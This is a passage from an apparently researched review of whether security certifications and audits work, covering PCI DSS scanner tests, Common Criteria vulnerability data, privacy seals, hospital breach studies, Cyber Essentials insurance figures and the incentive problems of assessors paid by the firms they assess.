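| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Stevens and colleagues consider the electricity standard the strongest of the three, but PCI DSS has the fewest issues for its length, with one for about every 18 controls, compared with one for about every four in each of the others. Neither measure reliably ranks standards, because their writers can divide the same requirement into any number of controls.

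Most of the PCI DSS issues came from missing or vague instructions. For example, firms had to fix the flaws that a penetration test found, but the standard gave no deadline and didn't say who was responsible. It also required assessors to check only a sample of systems for improperly stored card numbers, although card numbers have a fixed format, so software could easily search every machine.

Two provisions rewarded firms for doing less. If a firm used automated monitoring to detect unauthorised wireless equipment, the assessor had to check that the monitoring worked, so a firm without it had one fewer check to pass. The researchers rated this as low risk, but it shows how a checklist can discourage a useful precaution.

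They also objected that the standard concentrated on the part of the network holding card data, and said a firm could pass with no security controls anywhere else. That understates the standard's scope, but the worry is reasonable after the Target breach.

#### Did practitioners agree?

The researchers asked four experts who worked with the standards to judge 49 of the issues. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The results differed greatly between the standards.

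| Standard | Experts | Issues judged | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 2 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 1 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The researchers deliberately included most of the serious issues, so these figures don't mean that about three-quarters of all 148 are real. The experts confirmed only one of the three highest-rated issues, which was that the tax standard let an agency stop protecting IRS data if it replaced the data with identical information from another source. The expert on the electricity standard considered the second merely plausible, which was that operators would install software updates on live power systems without testing them first. The tax experts rejected the third, which concerned incomplete background checks, because New York City's practice was already stricter than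 the standard.

That rejection points to the method's main weakness. A gap in the text is a gap in practice only if organisations do no more than the text requires, and many do more. Stevens and colleagues reply that nothing obliges organisations to do more. All four experts had also seen auditors use these standards as checklists, so a literal reading is a reasonable way to find the minimum that an attestation guarantees.

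#### How the standards bodies responded

None of the three standards had a clear channel for reporting security problems in the standard itself. The researchers contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automatic replies. They then tried the organisations that catalogue software vulnerabilities, but US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, replied that CVE entries were for flaws in particular software. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, but the department's external affairs office told them to stop communicating with the researchers.

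About half of the issues in the IRS standard were in a section copied from old NIST guidance, which NIST had since updated twice. The standard still required people to change their passwords regularly, a rule that encourages them to write passwords down.

The card industry was more receptive. A member of the PCI Security Standards Council passed the findings to the group drafting version 4, and the researchers heard that the draft already extended the standard to a firm's whole network. The published version still lets firms keep properly isolated systems out of the assessment, so the change was evidently smaller than the researchers had understood. The expert who had helped write the electricity standard promised to raise the findings at future revisions, which were years away.

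### Hiring scanners for a deliberately flawed shop

While Stevens and colleagues examined the rules, Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested whether the companies that scan online shops detect violations of PCI DSS (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020). They built a working shop from popular open-source software, planted 35 violations in it, and ordered scans as an ordinary customer would.

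An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of the 35 flaws. The other six, such as storing card security codes in the database, were invisible from outside. Under the standard and the Council's guide for scanning companies, the shop had to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before it could pass.

The researchers used six scanning services, four of them on the Council's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with all its flaws. The researchers then fixed only what that service demanded and ordered another scan, to find out how flawed a shop could be and still pass.

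All six certified the shop with serious flaws remaining.

| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification | Flaws found but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

(Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because they use the same scanning system. One charged $2,995 a year and the other $495.)

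Scanner 2 did best by a wide margin, but it missed seven flaws, all of which the shop should have fixed. Two of them allowed SQL injection, the method intruders used to get into Heartland. No service found either of those two, or noticed that the shop sent passwords and other sensitive information over an unencrypted connection.

Rahaman and colleagues found two separate problems. One is that some flaws are hard to detect from outside. The services tested the shop extensively, each sending it between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many of them attempts at SQL injection and similar attacks. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better, finding only two of the seven flaws that Scanner 2 had missed. A stricter certification scheme wouldn't help much with these flaws unless the tools improved.

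The other problem is that services found flaws and certified the shop anyway. All six noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should have meant an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 treated it as one. Better tools won't solve this, because the services already had the information. They may have wanted to keep customers happy, or they may have chosen severity ratings carelessly, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

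Strictness has a drawback too. Scanner 2 also reported an SQL injection flaw that didn't exist, after misreading how the shop handled different currencies. The researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate. After that, a real shopkeeper might well switch to a less demanding service.

The planted flaws don't give a detection rate for real shops, because Rahaman and colleagues chose which flaws to plant, and a different selection would have produced different scores. Six services are also too few to establish whether approved scanners outperform others. But one shop is enough to prove that an approved company can issue a certificate despite flaws that the rules prohibit.

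#### What scanners can't check

Rahaman and colleagues also went through the longest self-assessment questionnaire for merchants and found that a scanner could automatically verify the answers to only 31 of its 340 questions. The rest depend on the merchant's honesty and competence. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for cheating, apart from a possible fine after a breach.

#### The survey of real shops

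The researchers also ran 17 quick checks on 1,203 websites that accepted card payments. They left out any test that might disrupt a live site, including the tests for SQL injection. Even so, 94% of the sites had at least one flaw and 86% had at least one that they should have fixed to comply.

The second figure depends heavily on one debatable item. 63% of the sites loaded a script from another company without checking whether somebody had altered it. This is a real risk, but only Scanner 2 reported it in the controlled test, so the industry evidently didn't regard it as a clear violation. Less debatable flaws were less common. For example, 14% of the sites didn't redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, 9% ran a vulnerable version of a remote-access program, and 5% left their database open to connections from the internet.

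The researchers also assumed that most of these sites had passed their scans, since banks require it, but they couldn't confirm this for each one. Some merchants may have had no valid scan. In that case the fault would lie with the banks that failed to ask for one, and the survey would be weak evidence about the scanners.

#### The Council's reply

The PCI Council took the findings seriously and passed the paper to the companies that run the test sites it uses to decide which scanning companies to approve. It said it keeps changing these tests so that scanning companies can't learn the answers, and that it warns or removes scanning companies after customer complaints. It also agreed that some flaws are hard to test for without disrupting a shop.

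An obvious weakness of the approval test, however, is that the scanning company knows it is being tested. Rahaman and colleagues posed as ordinary customers and observed how the services behaved when they had a sale to make.

### A trial of pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, that tested whether assessors do better under different incentives. Neither Patel's study nor the scanner test can show this.

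Pollution audits in Gujarat had a commercial arrangement very similar to that of computer security testing. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories had needed an annual audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Pollution audits are also well suited to research, because a second team can measure the same chimney or drain a few days later and check the auditor's figures.

The old system's formal safeguards limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one typically cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

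The trial covered 473 factories near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them were under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
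- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were close to the engineers' figures.

#### Effects on the reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air. The engineers' measurements put the true share at 41%. Of the auditors' figures, 73% were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Someone inventing a number would probably choose one in that range, because it complies and is still believable.

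Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system overstated the share of compliant readings by 29 percentage points. The new system cut this by 23 points, or about 80%, so some false reporting continued even with random assignment and surprise checks.

Several auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the factories in the new system, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. The auditors could measure pollution correctly all along, but the old system gave them little reason to do so.

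#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the final audits, factories in the new system also had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison group, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports the reduction as 28%. Duflo and colleagues think the factories responded because the regulator would now get reliable reports. The threat of punishment was credible, since about one factory in ten had lost its water or electricity supply at least once in the year before the trial.

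Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015, and software now assigns auditors to factories across the state. This shows that a government can run such a system at scale, though it isn't a second trial.

#### Does it matter who pays?

The trial introduced its changes as a package, so the result might owe more to the surprise checks or the higher fee than to the central fund. It therefore doesn't prove that assessors should not take money from the firms they assess.

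Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor win business, even with some checks. The paper also has non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The argument is plausible, but the trial didn't test a scheme with only central payment.

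### Applying the results to security assessors

The repeated measurements are the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A card company could send a second assessor to a random sample of firms shortly after the first, and compare the two reports. It could test scanning companies as Rahaman and colleagues did, by ordering scans of flawed shops under an invented name. The researchers spent only $1,198 on scanning fees, partly because two of the services offered free trials.

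Such checks would make assessors report conformance more truthfully, but they might improve security less than the trial reduced pollution. Gujarat's rules limited pollution itself, so a factory that began to comply polluted less. PCI DSS only requires measures that should make theft harder, and a second assessor with the same checklist would miss any weakness it doesn't cover. Finding such a weakness would take a review like Stevens and colleagues', or a tester who was free to ignore the checklist.

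Much of this evidence is also getting old. The scanner test and the review of PCI DSS both predate version 4, and the scanning companies may have improved since. In *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues ask whether certification by licensed laboratories works for apps that control internet-connected devices, and whether it works as well as consumers expect. Their study covers a different market with different assessors, so it can't replace new tests of the companies that scan online shops.

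## Population data: do certified products and firms do better?

To judge whether certification works, researchers need to know how many certified products and firms stayed secure, as well as which ones failed, and how similar uncertified ones fared. For Common Criteria, researchers have counted the certified products but lack a comparison group. Studies of websites, hospitals and British firms do make comparisons, but most of the firms chose whether to certify, and careful firms may be more likely to do so.

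### Known flaws in Common Criteria products

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky and colleagues tried to link every Common Criteria certificate to the publicly known vulnerabilities (CVEs) in the certified product. NIST's National Vulnerability Database records which products each CVE affects, but it identifies products differently from the Common Criteria schemes, so the researchers wrote a program to match them by name. For each certificate, the program picked out database entries with the same vendor and version number, measured how similar the product names were, and accepted the closest pairs. Version 5.1.2 could match an entry for version 5.1, because the researchers assumed that a flaw in one probably affects the other.

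Two of the researchers checked the program's matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct. A stricter rule would have raised this figure but missed more true matches.

The program found at least one vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7%). These shares are almost certainly too low, because the program found a database entry for only 684 certificates, and a product without an entry can't have a recorded flaw. Slightly more than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share is probably too high, because NIST often creates a product's entry only when somebody reports a flaw in it. The true share of certified products with a publicly known flaw could be almost anywhere between the low and high figures.

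Smart cards account for nearly a third of all certificates, but their makers seldom use the CVE catalogue. The program linked only two vulnerabilities to smart cards, ROCA and the Titan key flaw, which together affected 23 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of the rest of their analysis, so it provides little evidence about the products that normally get the strictest evaluations.

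About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Even the least demanding vulnerability analysis includes a search of public sources, so the evaluators may have missed flaws they should have found. Alternatively, the vendor may have patched the flaw without changing the version number, the program may have made a false match, or the flaw may have been outside the evaluation boundary, which the program didn't account for. Evaluators of one network camera, for example, assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is right, because certification documents don't list the patches a product contains.

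In at least one case, the delay was real. Three years after certification, a vendor used a maintenance update to fix three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. In another update, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that customers would keep it turned off.

#### Do higher assurance levels help?

If deeper scrutiny works, products evaluated at higher levels should have fewer and less severe flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether products that rank high on one scale also rank high on another. It ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical rankings). They tested both the overall EAL and the individual assurance requirements that make it up, and counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid.

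| Measure of scrutiny | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Version and change control | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Higher assurance had almost no correlation with the number of flaws. (The strongest of these correlations is 0.07 in the paper's text, but its table contains two of 0.08.) The correlation with severity was moderate, at −0.28, which means that the EAL accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity rankings.

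Evaluators may well be catching the worst flaws and missing minor ones, which would be useful. But the type of product could also explain the pattern. The usual severity scale gives higher scores to flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without logging in, so a router will tend to have worse scores than software that only local users can reach. If routers usually get lower assurance levels, severity will fall as the level rises even if the extra scrutiny achieves nothing. The severity figures also cover only the small minority of products with at least one known flaw.

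The last row of the table shows another difficulty. Vendors with better procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more flaws on record. Janovsky and colleagues write that they found no positive associations, but they tested only for negative ones. Their figures imply that this positive association would have met their threshold for significance if they had tested for it. The most likely explanation is that vendors with good procedures find and report more of their own flaws. The number of CVEs depends on how hard people look and how openly vendors report, as well as on how secure the product is.

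#### The missing control group

Janovsky and colleagues didn't match vulnerabilities to similar uncertified products, so their study can't show whether certification reduces flaws. They did compare the types of programming mistakes in certified products with those in an earlier study of open-source software. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, were the most common in certified products, followed by failures to check input. The eight most common types in the open-source study were all among the top 15 in certified products. Certification evidently doesn't eliminate any of the usual types of mistake, but the mix of flaws could be the same whether certified products had half as many flaws as others or twice as many.

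### Certified products that fail together

Smart cards are usually built from parts with their own certificates, so products can share a flaw. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues looked for such reuse among 5,394 certified products and found 2,712 references from one product's certification documents to another's. They then trained a program to distinguish products that reused another's components from those that merely mentioned an earlier version. Its expected accuracy was about 90%.

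About 62% of smart cards reused parts or evaluation results from another certified product, compared with less than 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. In November 2023, 23% of smart cards with valid certificates relied on ten components. A dozen components, mostly chips, supported more than 10% of all certified products.

To find out how far a flaw might spread, the researchers read 245 of the references leading to the most heavily used component in each of 15 groups of linked products. In 170 cases (69%), the product used the whole component it referred to, so a serious flaw in that component would probably affect the product too. *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to almost 6,000 certificates and again found that about a dozen components supported at least a tenth of the certificates.

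This makes failure rates misleading. If 100 smart cards are built on ten chips, they provide closer to ten independent tests of certification than 100. A survey of smart cards in 2016 would have found almost no known flaws. A year later, though the evaluators hadn't become worse, ROCA alone affected at least 16 certificates, and 119 others referred to those 16.

Concentration also has advantages. The most heavily used components tend to have higher assurance levels, so evaluators look hardest where a flaw would do the most damage. The German and Dutch schemes also require a fresh evaluation of the oldest component every 18 months. But the researchers found components older than that in 23% of the German smart-card evaluations that relied on earlier certificates, compared with 1% of the Dutch ones. The German figure could be too high because some fresh evaluations may not have been published.

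### Privacy seals on websites

Website seals are much easier to study, because researchers can test hundreds of thousands of sites automatically. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared popular websites with and without a privacy seal. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices. Its rival BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants more closely.

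Edelman took his safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. It entered a different email address into each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

| Group | Sites | Share rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
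| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman also compared only sites with sign-up forms and downloads, since these may be more likely both to want a seal and to fail one of SiteAdvisor's tests. Among these sites, those with a TRUSTe seal still did worse, though the difference was smaller. A difference also remained after he adjusted for traffic and type of web address.

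The seal probably attracted sites with dubious practices, rather than making sites worse, because such sites had more to gain from looking respectable and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. TRUSTe reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. In roughly the three years before the study, none of the 3,416 complaints it received led it to require a change at a member site. The share of bad sites among its members also rose, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. That trend is less certain, because Edelman applied recent ratings to past members and so assumed that sites hadn't changed.

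Many of the 50 bad sites may have followed TRUSTe's rules, which didn't limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to bundle advertising software with downloads. One certified site's privacy policy allowed it to share users' addresses, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. SiteAdvisor was therefore measuring something the seal didn't cover, though it was probably what visitors cared about. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

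The BBBOnLine result is weak evidence because it rests on three untrustworthy sites and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the seal's advantage persists when he allows for complexity, but in his table the estimate for complex sites is in the opposite direction and is also not significant. BBBOnLine's stricter checks may still have helped, but they were slow, and it later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

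### Hospitals

Hospitals are useful for research because they are similar to one another and their data breaches often become public. In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) used data from 243 hospitals to study how breaches and compliance affect each other. They estimated both effects together because compliance might prevent breaches, but a breach might also change how well a hospital complies. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on breaches.

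This fits the idea that a checklist adds little for an organisation that already manages security well. But the study measured perceived compliance, so a breach may have lowered a hospital's opinion of its compliance without changing its actual compliance.

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) examined a US programme that encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic health records and protect the data in them. It paired hospitals that attested to meeting the programme's first set of "meaningful use" standards with similar hospitals that had not attested, and compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. Comparing changes removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having always been more careful.

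The results depended on the type of breach:

- Breaches by outsiders fell in the short term, but there was no further improvement the following year.
- Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later.
- Malicious breaches by staff showed no link with attestation.

The early rise in accidents may be due to staff learning a new records system, or to hospitals noticing more of their mistakes once they had better records. The study's main confounder is that attesting hospitals were changing their technology and their security at the same time, and matching hospitals on their earlier characteristics can't separate the effects of the two. A hospital might also have attested just when new managers began to take security seriously. Even so, the design is stronger than a comparison of certified and uncertified organisations, and the study found a modest and uneven benefit.

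### Cyber Essentials

The most favourable figures come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year. In the year to February 2024, about 31,300 organisations held the ordinary certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Plus.

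#### What the government's evaluation measured

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from a research firm, is based on a survey of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats.

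This is weak evidence about actual security. The evaluation didn't count successful attacks, because they are infrequent and organisations may conceal them. Organisations without a certificate reported similarly high confidence in their security, which DSIT attributes to overconfidence, but the certificate holders could have been overconfident too. The certificate holders also thought it very likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. If so, the certificate itself changed little.

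The samples also had weaknesses. The survey relied on certification bodies to forward it to their clients, and some bodies may not have done so. For the comparison group, interviewers telephoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 responses, or about 6%. People who agree to discuss their security with an unknown caller may not be typical.

DSIT also cites two technical studies by Such and colleagues. The first, from 2015, examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet and found that the five controls dealt with 99% of them. The second, from 2019, looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms. Of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one firm, the controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%. These results are good reasons to adopt the controls, but they don't show how many certified firms apply them properly all year.

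#### Insurance claims

Insurance data is better evidence because it records actual losses. DSIT, quoting the government's National Cyber Security Centre, says that in 2022 certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. In her October 2024 speech as cybersecurity minister, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark put the reduction at 92% and said that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

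That comparison can't prove this, and the speech gave no sample size or method. A firm that chooses to certify probably also trains its staff and keeps good backups. Some certified organisations also get insurance with their certificate at no extra cost, and an organisation that never chose its policy may not think to claim on it. If the 92% figure includes these policies, it overstates the benefit.

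Still, self-selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. A 92% reduction means that uncertified organisations claimed about 12 times as often. If the certificate had no effect and organisations were either careful or careless, careless ones would have to claim at least 12 times as often as careful ones, and their share of the uncertified group would have to be at least 12 times their share of the certified group. This seems unlikely, particularly as many organisations certify for reasons unrelated to caution. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it. If the claims figures are sound, certification probably does reduce claims, though the effect could be much smaller than 92%.

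The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also describes a wealth manager that asked its 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and then had about 80% fewer security incidents. Self-selection matters less here because the partners didn't volunteer. But there was no control group, so we can't tell how much incidents would have fallen anyway, as they probably would have if the company introduced the rule after an unusually bad year.

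#### A bias in the other direction

Some organisations improve their security because they have recently been attacked. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviewed medium-sized and large businesses and wealthier charities repeatedly between 2021 and 2025. Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident by their first interview were more likely to report better adherence to the five Cyber Essentials controls at their second. Minor incidents had no clear effect.

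These organisations were also at higher risk. Of those that reported a harmful incident at the first interview, 57% reported another at the second, compared with 16% of those that had initially reported no incident other than phishing. If organisations tend to certify after an attack, certified organisations will include many that attackers find attractive or easy to harm. Simply comparing them with uncertified organisations would then make the certificate look less useful than it is.

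The survey relied on organisations' own reports of adherence, and many that claim to follow the controls have no certificate, so it can't show how large this bias is in the insurance figures. Because the gap in claims is so large, self-selection by careful firms is probably the stronger of the two, but an analyst would have to allow for both.

### Flaws removed before the certificate

Case reports leave out the flaws that assessors catch in time. Vulnerability counts miss many of them too, because a flaw that the vendor fixes before the product goes on sale may never get a CVE entry.

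TRUSTe (2006) made this point when it rejected Edelman's conclusions, which he had circulated before publication. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate, and every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. The company had an interest in saying so, and some of the changes may have been trivial edits to a privacy policy. But even if all the changes were worthwhile, Edelman could still be right, because a bad site can improve and still be worse than the average site without a seal.

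Better evidence comes from Rahaman and colleagues, who tested payment-card scanning services on a flawed online shop. All six services certified the shop too early, but by then it had 4 to 22 fewer detectable flaws than at the start. A real shopkeeper might have known about some of these flaws anyway, so the test shows how many flaws a scan can help remove, but not how many it usually does.

DSIT's interviews with 33 Cyber Essentials users suggest the same. Interviewees said that certification had shown them weaknesses they didn't know about, and that the controls then helped to fix them. This is plausible, especially for small firms without security staff, but interviews with 33 volunteers can't show how often this happens.

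Laboratories could provide much better figures because they know what they sent back to vendors. A useful count would separate security flaws from documentation errors, and product fixes from cases where the vendor claimed less. Patel's account of Common Criteria suggests that the second distinction matters, since some vendors resolve a mismatch by editing the Security Target.

Even a good count of the flaws found during assessment wouldn't be enough to show that certification is worth its cost. Vendors of uncertified products also test and fix them, and a certified vendor's own engineers might have found the same flaws later. The relevant measure is how many more flaws the vendor fixed because of the assessment, or how much sooner it fixed them.

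### Where the studies agree

The data agree most clearly on which types of attack certification may help prevent. Cyber Essentials covers common attacks from the internet, and its insurance claims figures are the best of any scheme here. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders for a time, but no fewer malicious breaches by their own staff. Basic requirements probably stop some routine attacks, at least in organisations that didn't already meet them. There is much less evidence that certification helps against a determined attacker or an insider.

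The studies also agree that a certificate is a poor measure of security when nobody knows who applied and what the assessor checked. The TRUSTe seal went disproportionately to bad sites. Verizon's comparison of breached and unbreached firms suggests that good controls go with fewer breaches, but this is evidence about the controls rather than the certificate. Schemes with stricter checks do not always do better, since the ordinary Cyber Essentials certificate has the best results and is based on self-assessment.

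### A study that would settle the question

The best way to test whether certification helps firms would be a randomised trial, and the wealth manager could have run its programme as one at little extra cost. It could have chosen half of its 2,800 partners by lot to certify in the first year and the rest in the second. Comparing incidents in the two groups during the first year would have ruled out self-selection, the effect of an earlier breach and any general change in the number of attacks as explanations for any difference.

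If 2% of firms had an incident each year, 1,400 uncertified firms would have about 28 incidents a year. An 80% reduction would leave about 6 in a certified group of the same size, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If certification only halved the rate, the trial would need about 2,300 firms in each group to detect the effect reliably. More than 31,000 organisations hold Cyber Essentials certificates, so a trial of that size is realistic. The researchers would have to count incidents the same way in both groups, preferably from insurers' or investigators' records, because certified firms might notice more of their incidents. They should also keep every firm in its original group, including those that fail the assessment or never finish it. Otherwise they would be comparing the more capable firms in one group with all the firms in the other.

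Randomising Common Criteria or FIPS 140 evaluations would be harder, since they take months or years and are expensive. A practical alternative would be to buy matched pairs of certified and uncertified products, such as firewalls of similar age, price and complexity, and have skilled testers spend the same number of hours on each. The testers wouldn't know which products had certificates and could attack anything, inside or outside the boundary. This would avoid relying on the CVE catalogue, where a product can look secure because nobody has examined it.

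Matched products would still come from different vendors, and the better vendors might be the ones that certify. The testers should therefore also attack the version of each certified product that the vendor first sent to the laboratory. Comparing that version with the certified one would show which flaws disappeared during the evaluation, and the laboratory's records would show which of those the evaluator had found. Products built on the same chip or software library would have to count as one group, so that a single shared flaw didn't decide the result.

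## Economic and logical explanations of the gap

Better data could measure the gap between conformance and security but wouldn't explain why it exists. Part of the explanation is logical and would hold even if every assessor were honest and skilled. The rest is economic and depends on who pays for an assessment, who applies for it and what work it rewards.

### What a finite list of tests can prove

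The logical argument has three premises:

1. A laboratory can run only a finite number of tests, and each one shows how the product behaved with one input under one set of conditions.
2. The product can receive far more inputs, in far more combinations, than anyone can test.
3. An attacker needs only one harmful behaviour among the untested cases, and can choose where to look.

A product can pass every test and still be insecure, because tests can confirm required behaviour but cannot rule out every harmful behaviour.

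Arithmetic supports the second premise. A device with 60 on/off settings has 1,770 pairs of settings and more than 10¹⁸ complete combinations. A laboratory that tried a million combinations a second would need over 36,000 years to try them all. Patel describes the tests as "a list, not a matrix", since evaluators mostly vary one setting at a time.

The third premise is that security differs from reliability. If a product handles 3,000 randomly chosen inputs correctly, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. That may be good enough when failures are accidental, but an attacker who finds an input that makes the product fail can use it every time.

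High-security locks are an example of the gap. American standards required them to resist picking for a set time but didn't mention "bumping", in which a burglar inserts a specially cut key and taps it with a soft hammer so that the pins jump clear. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, report that most high-security locks on the market were easy to open with techniques like this. They blame the standards, which lock makers had in effect written to cover threats they could handle. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which publishes one of the standards, set up a task force to rewrite it.

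#### When the argument weakens

The argument fails if a laboratory can cover every case. A function with a 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. For larger inputs, a mathematical proof can show that a component meets its specification whatever the input. In the early 1970s, a study for the US government recommended making an operating system's security depend on one component, small and simple enough to analyze and test completely. This idea led to the Orange Book, the American standard that preceded Common Criteria.

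A proof still covers only the specified properties. For example, a proof that a chip computes signatures correctly wouldn't rule out the timing leak behind EUCLEAK unless the specification also covered timing. Proofs are also expensive. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 18 experts on Common Criteria and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Both standards accept formal methods, but vendors seldom use them because of the cost, and aircraft developers sometimes have to teach the evaluators how the methods work.

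DO-178C offers a cheaper but partial solution, in which developers trace source code back to requirements and measure which code their tests run. This lets them find code that no test reaches or no requirement explains. These checks would probably have revealed that Juniper's X9.31 generator never ran, but they wouldn't have exposed the ROCA vulnerability, because Infineon's flawed formula ran as its designers intended.

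Even a complete check of one component doesn't cover the product around it. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to store keys, was the first product to reach FIPS 140 level 4. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, explain how an attacker could extract its keys without touching the hardware. The device's software let a user export a 112-bit key only in encrypted form, under another 112-bit key, because 56-bit keys were short enough to guess. But a 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the software didn't check that the halves belonged together. The attack had four steps:

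1. Ask the device to generate two 56-bit keys.
2. Find both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
3. Join them as the two halves of a 112-bit key, which the device accepts as full strength.
4. Export the device's other keys under this key, and decrypt them.

The FIPS evaluation covered the hardware and core software, but not the program that enforced the export rule. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers didn't know this. A wider boundary would have included the program, but an evaluator who tested its commands one at a time could still have missed an attack that depends on their order.

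### Who pays the assessor and who bears the loss

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* argues that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. This argument applies to certification, where the vendor chooses and pays the assessor and wants a certificate quickly and cheaply. Buyers see the certificate but not how hard the assessor looked, so they won't pay extra for a stricter assessment. If the product fails, much of the loss falls on people who chose neither the product nor the assessor. Strict assessors therefore lose business to lenient ones.

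The step about buyers comes from the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose half the used cars for sale are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the price falls towards $1,000 and nearly all the cars left are bad. Certification is supposed to solve this problem by letting buyers identify good products. But if buyers can't tell a careful assessment from a careless one, the same problem recurs in the market for assessments.

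Vendors didn't always choose the assessor. In 1970, a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware proposed that the head of the department running a computer system should have experts test it, so the organisation that would suffer from a breach would control the testing. The National Security Agency later evaluated products itself under the Orange Book. This removed the conflict of interest, but an evaluation often took two or three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. Under FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, commercial laboratories took over the testing, partly so that more products could be evaluated.

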